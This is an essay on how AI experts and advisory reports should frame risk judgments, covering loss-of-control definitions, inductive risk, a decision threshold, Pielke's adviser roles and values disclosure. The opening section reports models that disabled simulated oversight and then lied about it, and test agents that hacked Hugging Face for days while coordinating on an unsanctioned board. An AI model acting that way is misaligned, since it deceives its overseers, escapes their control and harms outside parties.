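# How AI experts and scientific advisory reports should state risk judgments

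## What a risk judgment contains and where value choices enter it

A risk judgment is a statement of what harm could occur, how likely and severe it is, or whether it is serious enough to act on. Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) make these judgments for governments and the public, usually on incomplete evidence, and they often disagree. Writing a risk judgment requires value choices, which are decisions that evidence alone cannot settle, such as which harms to discuss, what to call them, how much proof to require and which mistake would be worse.

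Expert judgments on AI reach the public mainly through official reports and signed statements. Governments started one such report, the International AI Safety Report, at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

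The United Nations has its own standing body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 to produce what the United Nations calls "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" analysis. The panel issued a Preliminary Report that July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and the United Nations (2026) has announced a first comprehensive report for 2027.

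Expert statements are much shorter public texts in which signatories assert a risk, demand a policy, or do both. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote one from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where signatories described AI systems operating outside anyone's control and "posing catastrophic and existential risks".

### The parts of one sentence

Suppose a drafter writes, "AI agents could cause a serious loss-of-control incident within five years." AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Loss of control means, roughly, that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop such a system. A reader can accept one part of the drafter's claim and reject another, so it helps to consider each part separately.

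The sentence gives no evidence. The drafter may have had laboratory results in mind. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. Bengio and colleagues also judged, in February 2026, that agents still could not sustain the long autonomous operation that a severe loss of control would require. Or the drafter may have been thinking of July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Laboratory tests and a real break-in support different conclusions, and the reader cannot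 tell which the drafter relied on.

The words "could" and "within five years" express the likelihood. "Could" only rules out impossibility, so it fits a 1% chance as well as a 90% chance. The deadline also matters, because a drafter who picks a longer period gets a larger number from the same belief. A risk of 2% a year, for example, comes to nearly 10% over five years.

Severity is how much damage the incident would do. The only indication of it here is the word "serious", which gives no unit. The drafter might mean deaths, financial losses, a week without electricity or a bad month for one company.

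"Serious" also expresses a verdict, which is different from severity. "A 10% chance of an incident costing $1 billion" states a likelihood and a severity. "That is too high to ignore" is a verdict on them, and two people can agree on both figures but disagree on the verdict. Calling a risk "serious" also implies a call to act. A minister who reads this in an official report will probably take it as a request to do something, though it doesn't specify whether that should be mandatory testing, liability law, research funding or a halt to development.

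### Choosing and describing the risk

Value choices enter when the drafter selects which risks to cover, before weighing any evidence. In *The importance of values for science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2023) gives the example of someone who spends years counting every leaf on a tree. The results would be accurate but not worth having for that reason alone. People need some view of what matters to choose what to study, and the drafter needs one to choose the chapters of a report on AI risk.

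Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. They narrowed the scope because high uncertainty at the frontier makes careful analysis more useful there, and because the UN panel was going to cover broader ground. The panel confined itself to "some of the most pressing" risks and opportunities, and its mandate excludes military uses. Both selections are defensible, but neither follows from data, since no measurement shows that a risk is pressing. A reader worried mainly about autonomous weapons will get little help from the panel, however good its science is.

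The definition of a risk can change its estimated likelihood more than any new experiment would. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a much narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They leave out what they call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) thought the term "loss of control" was "poorly defined to date", and read literally it covers even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails.

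The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the drafter's five-year forecast depends on a definition of loss of control that most readers will never look up. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that the agents had "escaped" OpenAI's control. That is a fair description under the EU wording, because nobody was reliably directing agents that spent days attacking another company, and the forecast would already have come true. Under the stricter definition it has not, since the attack ended and OpenAI was able to investigate it. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control in this stricter sense implausible altogether.

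Stix and colleagues try to fix this by dividing loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and their example is human extinction. They argue that without a usable definition, policymakers may raise false alarms over minor events and also miss early warnings. If a drafter names the degree, readers can at least see which event the forecast concerns.

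### How much evidence is enough

A third value choice is what standard of proof to require before acting. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted because nobody had shown that the models were safe. If they had required proof of danger first, the same test results would have led them to add no extra safeguards.

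Philosophers discuss this choice as a problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires far more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

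In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas extended the argument to choices researchers make before they announce a conclusion, using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in animals. Some animals develop cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how much higher the cancer rate must be in dosed animals to count as an effect. A stricter standard yields fewer false positives (harmless chemicals that look dangerous) but more false negatives (dangerous ones that look harmless). Reducing both errors at once requires a better test, such as one with more animals. Douglas found the same trade-off in the choice of methods and in decisions about which data to accept.

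Simple arithmetic makes the dependence on values exact. Let p be the probability that a harm will occur unless someone acts. Let C1 be the cost of acting needlessly and C2 the cost of failing to act when the harm is real, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Someone who acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1. Someone who waits is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost of waiting is p × C2. Acting is the cheaper course when

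(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2,

which rearranges to

**p > C1 / (C1 + C2).**

If a needless precaution causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed harm causes a loss of 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, and it falls quickly as the missed harm gets worse.

| Cost of a missed harm (C2), with C1 = 1 | Act if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
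| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Two officials could read the same studies, both put the chance of a serious incident at 10%, and still disagree about whether the government should act. One thinks a missed incident is 19 times as bad as a needless rule and concludes that the government should act. The other thinks it is 4 times as bad and concludes that the government should wait. Neither has misread the evidence or made an error in reasoning. Further research on the probability will lead them to agree only if it moves their estimate below 5% or above 20%. C2 depends partly on how much damage an incident would do, which is a factual question they may also dispute, and partly on a judgment of how much that damage matters.

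The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing is generous to precaution. Safety rules cost money even when the danger is real, and they may not work. If the precaution costs 1 unit in every case and always prevents the harm, the threshold in the 19-to-1 example rises only slightly, to about 5.3%. If it prevents just half the damage, the threshold doubles to about 10.5%, and the first official's case for acting disappears. (The 5% here has nothing to do with the 5% significance level common in statistics, which limits how often a test raises a false alarm when there is no effect to find.)

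Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They do not quantify either harm. A drafter who calls a risk "serious" has in effect weighed the two harms, even if no one has put numbers on them.

### Adding up unlike harms

The formula needs a single number for C2, but AI incidents cause different kinds of harm. Suppose one incident would disrupt payment systems at a cost of $10 billion and kill nobody, while another would kill 50 people and do little other damage. The payment failure is worse only if a death is treated as equivalent to a loss of less than $200 million. A drafter who ranks the two incidents, or calls one "serious" and the other "moderate", is therefore judging whether a death should count for more or less than that amount.

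Stix and colleagues had to make a value choice when they plotted 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence. They used economic impact as a proxy for both, which makes the scenarios comparable but gives little weight to harms that barely show up in economic figures. It also counts a dollar lost by a poor country the same as a dollar lost by a rich one. The UN panel notes that many of the harms it describes fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged. Whether such harms should therefore count for more in the total is also a question about values, as is how to weigh many small injuries against a slight chance of catastrophe.

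### Whether values belong in science

Many scientists and philosophers would like to keep value choices out of science. The value-free ideal, as Hoyningen-Huene (2023) sets it out in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, lets non-scientific values guide the choice of topic but not the assessment of evidence and claims. Rudner and Douglas reject the ideal, and *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, ranks their argument among the strongest against it. Defenders answer that scientists can report probabilities and leave others to decide whether to accept a claim. The philosopher Ernan McMullin held that the people who apply the science should weigh the consequences of error. Douglas replied that those people never see many of the choices, because researchers make them while selecting methods and sorting data.

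Drafters of an advisory report face value choices whichever side of that argument is right. If Rudner and Douglas are right, the science behind the report already contains such choices. If the defenders are right, the underlying research may be free of them, but the drafters still select the risks, name them and decide whether to use the word "serious", all for readers who are about to make decisions. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. A strict believer in the value-free ideal could strike "serious" from the drafter's sentence and replace "could" with a percentage, but the percentage would still depend on whether "loss of control" meant what the EU means by it or what Bengio and colleagues mean.

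## Choosing the adviser's role: informing a decision or arguing for one

A drafter who has defined "loss of control" and put a percentage on it still has to decide whether to stop there, set out what a government could do, or argue for one response. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies how governments use expertise, sorted these choices into four roles in *The Honest Broker* (2007). Later writers on scientific advice often start from Pielke's scheme, even when they think it is wrong.

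### Four ways to recommend a restaurant

Pielke explains the roles with the example of a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner. A pure scientist gives the visitor the government's dietary guidelines, which are accurate but don't help in choosing a restaurant. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers factual questions, such as which waterfront restaurants serve lobster. An issue advocate promotes one favourite restaurant. An honest broker describes all the options and lets the visitor choose. In a talk that The Working Waterfront covered, the advocate sent Pielke to McDonald's, which raised the question of whether the adviser owned stock in the company.

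Pielke (2015), in *Five Modes of Science Engagement*, writes that an advocate wants to reduce the available options, often to one, while an honest broker wants to clarify or expand them. The word "honest" can mislead, since an advocate may be entirely truthful. The pure scientist hardly exists, because research funders expect the work to be relevant to something. Nobody who agrees to write an AI risk report can claim that role.

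Which role suits a question depends on how far people agree on values and how uncertain the outcomes are. Pielke asks readers to imagine sitting in an auditorium with 50 other people when someone shouts that a tornado is coming. Everyone wants to live, so information about the storm's path and timing will largely settle whether to go down to the basement. If the same people had to decide whether their community should permit abortion, no amount of new information would bring the two sides together. In the chapter *Values* (online 2012), Pielke concludes that science plays a different part when people share values and uncertainty is low than when the reverse is true. A science arbiter is enough in the tornado case. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson 2022) explains that when values conflict and uncertainty is high, Pielke leaves the expert a choice between issue advocacy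 and honest brokering.

### A containment test and a halt to development

Whether AI agents in a particular test environment can reach the public internet is a narrow question that a committee can answer as a science arbiter. After the Hugging Face break-in, probably no developer or regulator would want agents to get out unnoticed, and engineers can investigate by attacking the environment themselves and counting how often they succeed. If a minister asks instead whether the isolation is "good enough", the committee needs to know what failure rate the government will tolerate, which depends on how the government weighs a missed harm against a needless precaution.

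The law can also turn a technical question into a political one. *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007) notes that under the US Clean Air Act, a finding that a pollutant endangers health automatically triggers regulation. Companies and campaigners who care about the regulation therefore fight over the finding. The same could happen to a containment test if a law required developers to stop work whenever a model failed it.

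People disagree about whether governments should halt the development of more capable AI, partly because their values differ. Some would give up years of medical and economic progress to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, and others would not. They also disagree about how much power a state should have over research. The facts are uncertain too, including how likely a loss of control is, whether inspectors could verify a halt and whether the work would move to another country. Better evidence might settle whether inspectors could verify a halt, but it would not satisfy someone who objects in principle to a ban on research.

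Under Pielke's conditions, an expert who takes on this question must act as either an advocate or an honest broker. An advocate would argue for or against a halt. An honest broker might compare voluntary company commitments, mandatory testing, liability for damage, a cap on the computing power used in training, a pause that starts when a model crosses a stated danger threshold, and an immediate international halt. The broker would explain how each option is likely to affect the risk, what it would cost and who would pay.

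These classifications can change. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies who reviewed Pielke's book for American Scientist (2008), objects that new knowledge keeps moving issues across the line between tornado politics and abortion politics. People once treated burning carbon as a private matter, for example, until climate research led them to see it as harmful. If experiments showed that one training method reliably produced models that disabled their own oversight, a ban on that method might become almost as easy to agree on as sheltering from a tornado, even while a general halt remained contested. "AI risk" is too broad a topic for a single role, so a drafter should choose one for each question.

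### How to recognise stealth advocacy

Stealth advocacy is arguing for a policy while presenting it as something science dictates. On the Free Mind Podcast (2023), Pielke gave the example of people who say that, according to the UN's climate panel, the world has to halve emissions by 2030. They leave out the condition "if we want a chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees". Governments negotiated that target, and including the condition lets readers see that someone chose it.

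A single loaded adjective can also argue for a decision. In *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy*, the fisheries biologist Lackey (2007) objects to ecologists calling a habitat "degraded" or "healthy", since a clear-cut forest is worse for spotted owls and better for black-tailed deer. He wants scientists to write "increase", "decrease" or "change" instead. Loaded words in writing about AI include "safe", "responsible" and "reckless". Lackey's rule is too strict for a report on risk, which can hardly avoid the word "harm", but readers can still ask what standard the writer is applying when such words appear.

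Another sign is a policy argument that consists mainly of finding errors in the other side's science. *When Scientists Politicize Science* (Pielke, 2006) examines the fight over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book in which the statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners claimed. Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the science of forests but agreed about what to do, while on climate they largely agreed about the science but disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit emissions. Winning the scientific argument would not have settled the policy in either case.

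The invented sentences below show how these signs might look in a text on AI. They also show another common sign, a recommendation that mentions no alternatives.

| Stealth version | What is missing | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| "The science shows that we must pause training." | The goal | "If the goal is to keep this risk below 1% a year, our estimates imply a pause." |
| "The company's release was reckless." | The standard | "The company released the model before finishing its own tests." |
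| "The evidence supports licensing." | The alternatives | "Licensing would reduce this risk more than liability would, and cost more." |
| "Opponents of a pause misread the data." | The clash of values | "Opponents accept our estimate but think the risk is worth taking." |

Pielke goes further and counts a scientific statement as stealth advocacy even if the expert only wanted to inform people, because campaigners on a polarised issue will use any statement that suits them. That stretches the idea too far, since a bare measurement would become advocacy as soon as a lobbyist quoted it. Smith (2008), in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, replies that politicians use everybody's work to advance their causes and that Pielke should accept this. It is fair to hold drafters responsible for their wording, but they cannot control who quotes it.

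### The case for speaking out

In the spring of 1945, scientists working on the atomic bomb tried to persuade the US government not to use it in a surprise attack on civilians. They did not claim authority on national policy, but wrote that they had a duty to urge action because events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" unknown to everyone else. Howard (2014) cites them in *The Scientist qua Scientist Has a Duty to Advocate and Act*.

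Thompson (2020), in *The Professional Ethics of Witnessing Professionals*, explains where such a duty could come from. Professionals have expert knowledge, influence and privileges granted by society, so they owe more than ordinary citizens do when they see a grave threat. The duty grows with their knowledge and influence, and also when the leaders who ought to be raising the alarm are ignoring the threat. Thompson thinks the duty clearly applies to an existential threat, but not to every social harm, because professionals have other obligations.

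Staff at AI companies fit this description unusually well. In June 2024, 13 people, including current and former researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking (Insurance Business, *Experts warn of 'human extinction' if risks of AI ignored*). Sometimes only a company's staff know that a model failed an internal test, whereas anyone can look up global temperature records. Saunders (2024), who signed the letter, told a US Senate committee about leaving OpenAI after losing faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own.

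Keeping quiet can also distort what the public hears. In *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?* (2020), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes describes research with two colleagues on scientists who contribute to environmental assessments. The scientists feared that their peers would think less of them for overstating a threat, and most seemed much less worried about the harm of understating one. If experts guard only against overstatement, the warnings that reach the public will be too mild. This evidence comes from earth and environmental scientists, and AI researchers may feel less of this pressure. In *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks*, SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that three of the world's most prominent computer scientists had endorsed the letter.

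If experts decline to interpret the evidence, someone else will. That may be a lobbyist, and AI companies can afford good ones. Smith recalls a 2003 meeting at which the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee both said they would first ask their favourite lobbyist for scientific advice, because the lobbyist would be quick, would know the issue and could not risk a reputation for inaccuracy.

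This duty supports some kinds of speech better than others. Thompson lists four, from least to most activist: reporting findings, warning of dire consequences, criticising those who stand in the way, and lobbying for particular policies. Thompson thinks one of the most suitable roles is Oreskes's "sentinel", who raises the alarm forcefully but does not lobby for a particular remedy. Oreskes also asks experts to show restraint outside their own field. The climate scientist James Hansen put global warming on the public agenda by testifying to Congress in 1988, but later angered many allies by campaigning for nuclear power. Sometimes the same expertise does cover the remedy. The chemist Sherwood Rowland had worked out that certain chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, so he had good grounds for saying that governments should control them. An engineer who has watched AI agents escape from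 a test environment knows a lot about containment, but probably has no special insight into whether China and the United States would keep to a treaty.

### The case for restraint

Lackey agrees that scientists should take part in policy debates and tells them to be "brutally frank" about the facts, but objects when they press their own policy preferences. In the American Northwest, biologists can estimate what removing a dam would do to the salmon, but the public and its officials have to weigh the salmon against everything else, and Lackey says they do not need a biologist's opinion on how to do that. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher's estimate of the chance of losing control deserves extra weight, but the researcher's opinion about how much economic growth to give up to reduce that chance does not. The public did not elect the researcher to make that trade and cannot vote the researcher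 out. Saunders gave this point some support by calling, in testimony, for public involvement in deciding how to limit risks that fall on everyone.

Advocacy can also damage evidence that everyone needs. In 2003 the journal *Climate Research* published a paper arguing that the climate of the twentieth century was not unusual. Pielke observed, without giving a count, that many scientists' opinions of the paper's quality matched their positions on the Kyoto Protocol perfectly. If experts' verdicts on a study of AI deception followed their views on halting AI development, a minister could learn nothing about the study by asking them. This would also hurt researchers who had never campaigned for anything. Experimenters have directly tested whether advocacy also reduces the public's trust in experts.

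Pielke adds that campaigning takes time away from work that might make the political choice easier. While some scientists argued about regulating the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, others invented substitutes, which helped persuade industry to accept regulation. Better ways to contain AI agents could similarly make the choice about a halt easier.

Restraint is hardest to defend when an expert believes that only one measure would prevent a catastrophe. It would be strange to warn that AI may kill everyone and then decline to discuss what might stop it. Such an expert can lay out the options without choosing among them, if honest brokering is possible at all.

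### Whether anyone can be an honest broker

Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites, which show customers what flights exist without telling them where to go. Policies are harder to list than flights. No list can include them all, so whoever draws one up makes a value choice about which policies deserve attention. For example, adding government ownership of AI companies to the six AI policies above would make mandatory testing look moderate, while adding a policy of speeding up development to stay ahead of a rival country would make it look strict.

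Jasanoff also doubts that more options are always better. In 1984 a British commission on embryo research proposed that scientists be allowed to experiment on embryos, under regulation, only up to 14 days. This narrowed the choice, and is thought to have given scientists and the public a limit both could accept. Jasanoff would prefer experts to be honest brokers of "scientific alternatives" who disclose the limits of their information and how uncertain they are. Thompson objects that a balanced list of options does not alert people to danger. Smith calls the honest broker a unicorn, because every real adviser has interests and values.

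Pielke accepts much of this for individuals. He thinks one person rarely knows everything relevant to a policy and has trouble seeing it from several sides, so brokering is best left to committees with official standing and good connections to policymakers. Smith answers that the UN's climate panel is already a broad committee, and that Pielke still accuses it of stealth advocacy. But Pielke had argued two years earlier that the panel does not broker, because it tries to stay neutral by leaving out policy alternatives. On this view, a committee needs both a varied membership and instructions to set out options.

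It also needs members without a stake in the answer, or at least a balance of stakes. Pielke describes a panel of 32 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration that voted on whether to allow sales of the painkillers Bextra and Vioxx. Ten of them had recently consulted for the makers of the drugs under review, and they voted 9 to 1 in favour of each drug. The others voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 to keep Vioxx off the market, so the ten reversed both results. Many people who understand frontier AI work or have worked for the companies that build it, so a committee on AI policy could easily have the same problem.

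Drawing up a list of options still involves a value choice, even with these replies. A committee whose members disagree can at least keep any one of them from controlling the list, and it can publish the options it rejected and its reasons. Pielke describes advocacy as "a noble calling" and says democracies need people in all four roles, so not everyone should be a broker. Pielke also says brokers may be unnecessary when advocacy groups together already cover the available choices.

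Dotson compares Pielke's ideal with a different one from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom thought that no expert has the time, information or neutrality to work out what is in the public interest. Experts should instead be "thoughtful partisans", who admit whose interests their work serves but use it to help opposing groups find something they can all accept. Dotson's example is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute, whose scientists can help companies find affordable substitutes for toxic chemicals without first proving how dangerous each chemical is. A thoughtful partisan who favoured a halt to AI development might design an incident-reporting system that companies would accept even if they dismissed the risk of extinction.

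Dotson concedes that this approach tends to produce gradual change. Gradual change works well when people can learn from each failure and try again, but it is a poor defence against an irreversible disaster. How well Lindblom's ideal suits AI therefore depends partly on how likely such a disaster is, and the experts disagree about that.

### Keeping the roles apart

The simplest precaution is to give each document one role and state it on the first page. A technical report on containment should answer its sponsors' questions and not end with a call for a halt. If its authors believe a halt is necessary, they can publish that argument separately, where readers will expect advocacy and can judge it as such.

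Experts who give a personal view should label it and say what it is based on. Lackey asks scientists who advocate to make clear to everyone that they have stepped out of their scientific role. On the podcast, the host described a scientist who explains what the evidence implies for a climate target, then says "I personally am concerned" and why, and only then argues for a policy. Pielke called that "perfectly fine". An AI researcher could likewise write, "I put this risk at 2%. I think that is too high, because I care more about avoiding extinction than about faster growth." Labels have limits, since Pielke doubts that people can set aside their values. A label helps even less when the chair of an official report also campaigns.

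Governments can go further and give the roles to separate bodies. Pielke told ALLEA, the federation of European academies, that advisory bodies do well when they have a clear mandate and plenty of experience, and gave vaccine approval committees as an example (*It Is Really Important for Experts to Know When They Are Helping*, 2022). For AI, a technical committee could run or check tests and answer factual questions about them. A second committee, including economists, lawyers and both supporters and opponents of a halt, could set out policies and their likely effects. Professional associations and individual experts could then argue for the policies they preferred. Advocates organise themselves, but governments would have to set up the policy committee because few people will volunteer to write a fair account of policies they oppose.

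## Disclosing value choices: what to say and what disclosure cannot do

Experts make value choices whether they inform a decision or argue for one, and they must decide which of these choices to disclose. Values disclosure means telling readers which value choices shaped a judgment and how. Many philosophers of science recommend it. Others think it confuses readers or damages trust, and some of them have proposed alternatives.

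### Four things an expert could disclose

Suppose a member of a government committee writes, "There is about a 10% chance that AI agents will escape human control and cause at least $1 billion of damage within five years. That is high enough to justify mandatory testing." The invented disclosures below all concern this judgment.

The writer could start by stating personal values: "I would give up some economic growth to avoid even a small chance of catastrophe." Readers then learn which way the writer probably leans, but not whether those values affected the 10% estimate, the call for testing, or neither.

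A disclosure of financial and institutional interests might read, "AI developers pay for a third of my laboratory's research, and I advise a company that sells safety tests." This gives readers a reason to check the work more carefully. But the developers might prefer a low risk estimate and the testing company a high one, so readers cannot work out how to correct for either.

The writer could also disclose a value choice made in the analysis: "I assumed that failing to prevent an incident would be 19 times as bad as imposing tests that turn out to be unnecessary." Under the formula for deciding when to act, that assumption sets a threshold of 5%. A reader who thinks 19 is too high can then see which assumption to dispute.

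Finally, the writer could show how the result would change under different values: "If a missed incident is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and a 10% risk does not justify the tests. The answer changes when it is 9 times as bad." (The formula gives a break-even ratio of (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 10%.) This disclosure helps readers most because those with different values can reach a conclusion without redoing the analysis or knowing anything about the writer.

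Such choices can have a large effect. Schroeder's *Democratic Values* (2021) examines the Global Burden of Disease Study, whose first major release in 1996 attributed almost 11% of the world's disease burden to psychiatric conditions. The researchers had made two value choices, giving future health losses less weight than present ones, and losses in the middle years of life more weight than losses among infants or the elderly. Without those weightings, the psychiatric share fell from 10.5% to 5.6%. The researchers calculated and published the lower figure but did not qualify their headline claim. This kind of disclosure belongs beside the main result, because few readers will look for it in an annex.

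Interests matter too, but knowing them rarely settles a dispute. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* (Elliott and Resnik, 2014) describes how 18 journal editors attacked European plans to regulate chemicals that disrupt hormones. An investigation found that 17 of the 18 had ties to regulated industries. Readers needed to know that, but they could not learn from it whether low doses of these chemicals are harmless. Elliott and Resnik think the argument over low doses would have been clearer if both sides had said how much evidence they required to accept that a safe dose exists.

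### The case for disclosure

Elliott and Resnik argue that trying to hide the values in scientific advice may damage objectivity and public trust, and that openness may serve science and policy better.

Readers who know about a value choice can adjust for it. Metzen's *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025) gives the example of a city manager planning for floods. If climate modellers say whether they included worst-case scenarios or only the more plausible ones, the manager can pick the projections that suit the city's priorities. An energy minister who dreads a long blackout could treat the committee's 10% estimate the same way.

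Readers can also check whether experts used values only where they should. Heather Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. On this view, the committee may demand less proof because an incident would be terrible, but it may not raise its estimate from 2% to 10% for that reason. Metzen explains that, on Douglas's account, experts need to state their evidence, how much evidence they required and what would change their conclusion.

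The aim is warranted trust, which is trust based on good reasons to think that an expert is competent, reliable, honest and concerned about the people affected. An expert who writes "19 is my own judgment, and you may prefer another number" shows some honesty and respect, and tells readers where technical expertise stops.

How much a committee has to do depends on which of these benefits it wants. Metzen distinguishes making information available, explaining it so that its audience can use it, and answering criticism. Posting declarations on a government website does only the first. A list of members' values may be enough for readers who only want to know whether the experts share their values. The committee usually has to give an explanation to show that values played a proper part, and it has to reply to its critics and revise its work to correct a bad assumption.

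### Choices that experts miss and readers cannot trace

Experts cannot disclose a value choice they do not know they made. Elliott and Resnik cite psychological studies suggesting that financial interests can sway even people who know about the danger and are trying to be objective. People also tend to underestimate the effect. One of the 18 editors called it "very stupid" to think that working with industry had influenced the editor's opinion.

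Other people can often see value choices that the expert misses. Elliott and Resnik recommend appointing scientists from a range of stakeholder groups to advisory bodies partly for this reason. Metzen mentions the women's health movement, which helped expose questionable assumptions in medical research and care. An AI committee could ask a supporter and an opponent of halting AI development to search its draft for value choices. They would still miss any assumption they shared, which is a real danger if both are AI researchers.

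A committee could not usefully list all its value choices even if it knew them. Schroeder counted more than ten that made a non-trivial difference to the Global Burden of Disease Study. Defenders of disclosure reply that experts should mention only the choices that could reasonably change what a reader believes or does, much as a doctor explains the main risks of an operation without describing every stitch. By that standard, experts giving the 10% judgment should disclose the definition of loss of control and the 19-to-1 ratio, but probably not the choice of a $1 billion cut-off over a $1.1 billion one.

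Schroeder's main objection is that readers often cannot tell how a disclosed value choice affected the result. If a researcher classifies non-consensual kissing as sexual assault rather than as a broader category of misconduct, most people can see how that affects the total. Few could trace the effect of a value choice in the statistics for combining climate models, and hardly anyone could work out how ten such choices interact. In those cases, Schroeder writes, transparency "doesn't amount to much more than a warning".

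Experts can show readers how value choices affect results by publishing the results under different choices. Readers can see that a figure has changed from 10.5% to 5.6% without understanding disease statistics. But this works only for a few important choices, since ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 sets of results. It is also harder for AI than for disease, because many estimates of AI risk come from expert judgment rather than a model that can be run again. The committee would have to ask its members for a new estimate under each definition of loss of control.

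Simply disclosing an interest can even make advice worse. Metzen describes "moral licensing", in which advisers feel freer to give biased advice once they have disclosed an interest, and "strategic exaggeration", in which they overstate their case because they expect their audience to discount it. Schroeder notes that medical schools and journals increasingly ban significant conflicts of interest because disclosing them does little to help readers interpret a study. Governments that appoint AI advisers may also have to ban the largest conflicts, an issue already raised in the dispute over interests on the UN panel.

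### When openness costs trust

The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Part of the argument is that many people hold a "false folk philosophy of science", in which good science is free of values. If a climate scientist tells them that values influenced a finding, they may conclude that the scientist did something wrong, even if the influence was legitimate. On AI, a lobbyist could present the committee's 19-to-1 disclosure as "Experts admit they weighted the scales".

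John's paper reminded Moore (2018) of a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some of the doctors feared, without good evidence, that patients might kill themselves. Moore argues that experts often distrust the public, and that this matters at least as much as the public's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects the view that experts may be less than open in order to keep the public's trust.

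Concealment also does practical harm. It leaves the false picture of science in place, so the next admission will do just as much damage. If someone later finds the 19-to-1 assumption in a leaked draft, readers will have reason to doubt the committee's honesty as well as its objectivity. In the "Climategate" affair, climate sceptics used leaked emails from the University of East Anglia to accuse scientists of fraud. Metzen notes that John treats the affair as an example of the dangers of transparency, while others blame the damage on too little transparency.

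John proposes instead that scientists avoid "wishful speaking", which roughly means telling people what the speaker would like them to believe. Hiding value choices to protect public trust may itself be wishful speaking.

John has a better point about time, since teaching people how science works is slow and some decisions are urgent. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so the best way to increase trust at present is to lie. The article calls this a serious problem and recommends correcting the public's idealised view of science. Experiments on disclosing values have had mixed results. A committee that cannot wait for better science education can at least add this sentence: "Any threshold depends on which mistake you think is worse, and this is the one we used."

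### When scrutiny changes the reasoning

In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that demands for public explanation can damage expertise. Experts who must justify their actions to non-experts are under pressure to give reasons that anyone can assess, though only other experts can assess many of their real reasons. That pressure distorts what they say and do. A skilled paediatrician, for example, can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent help, but may not be able to justify this in terms an outsider could check.

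Some experts will invent a reason for the record. Others will take only actions they can defend in public, or start to treat the public measure as their goal. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how the US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. Reducing poverty can prevent trafficking, but it also leaves fewer traffickers to convict, so a successful programme could count as a failure.

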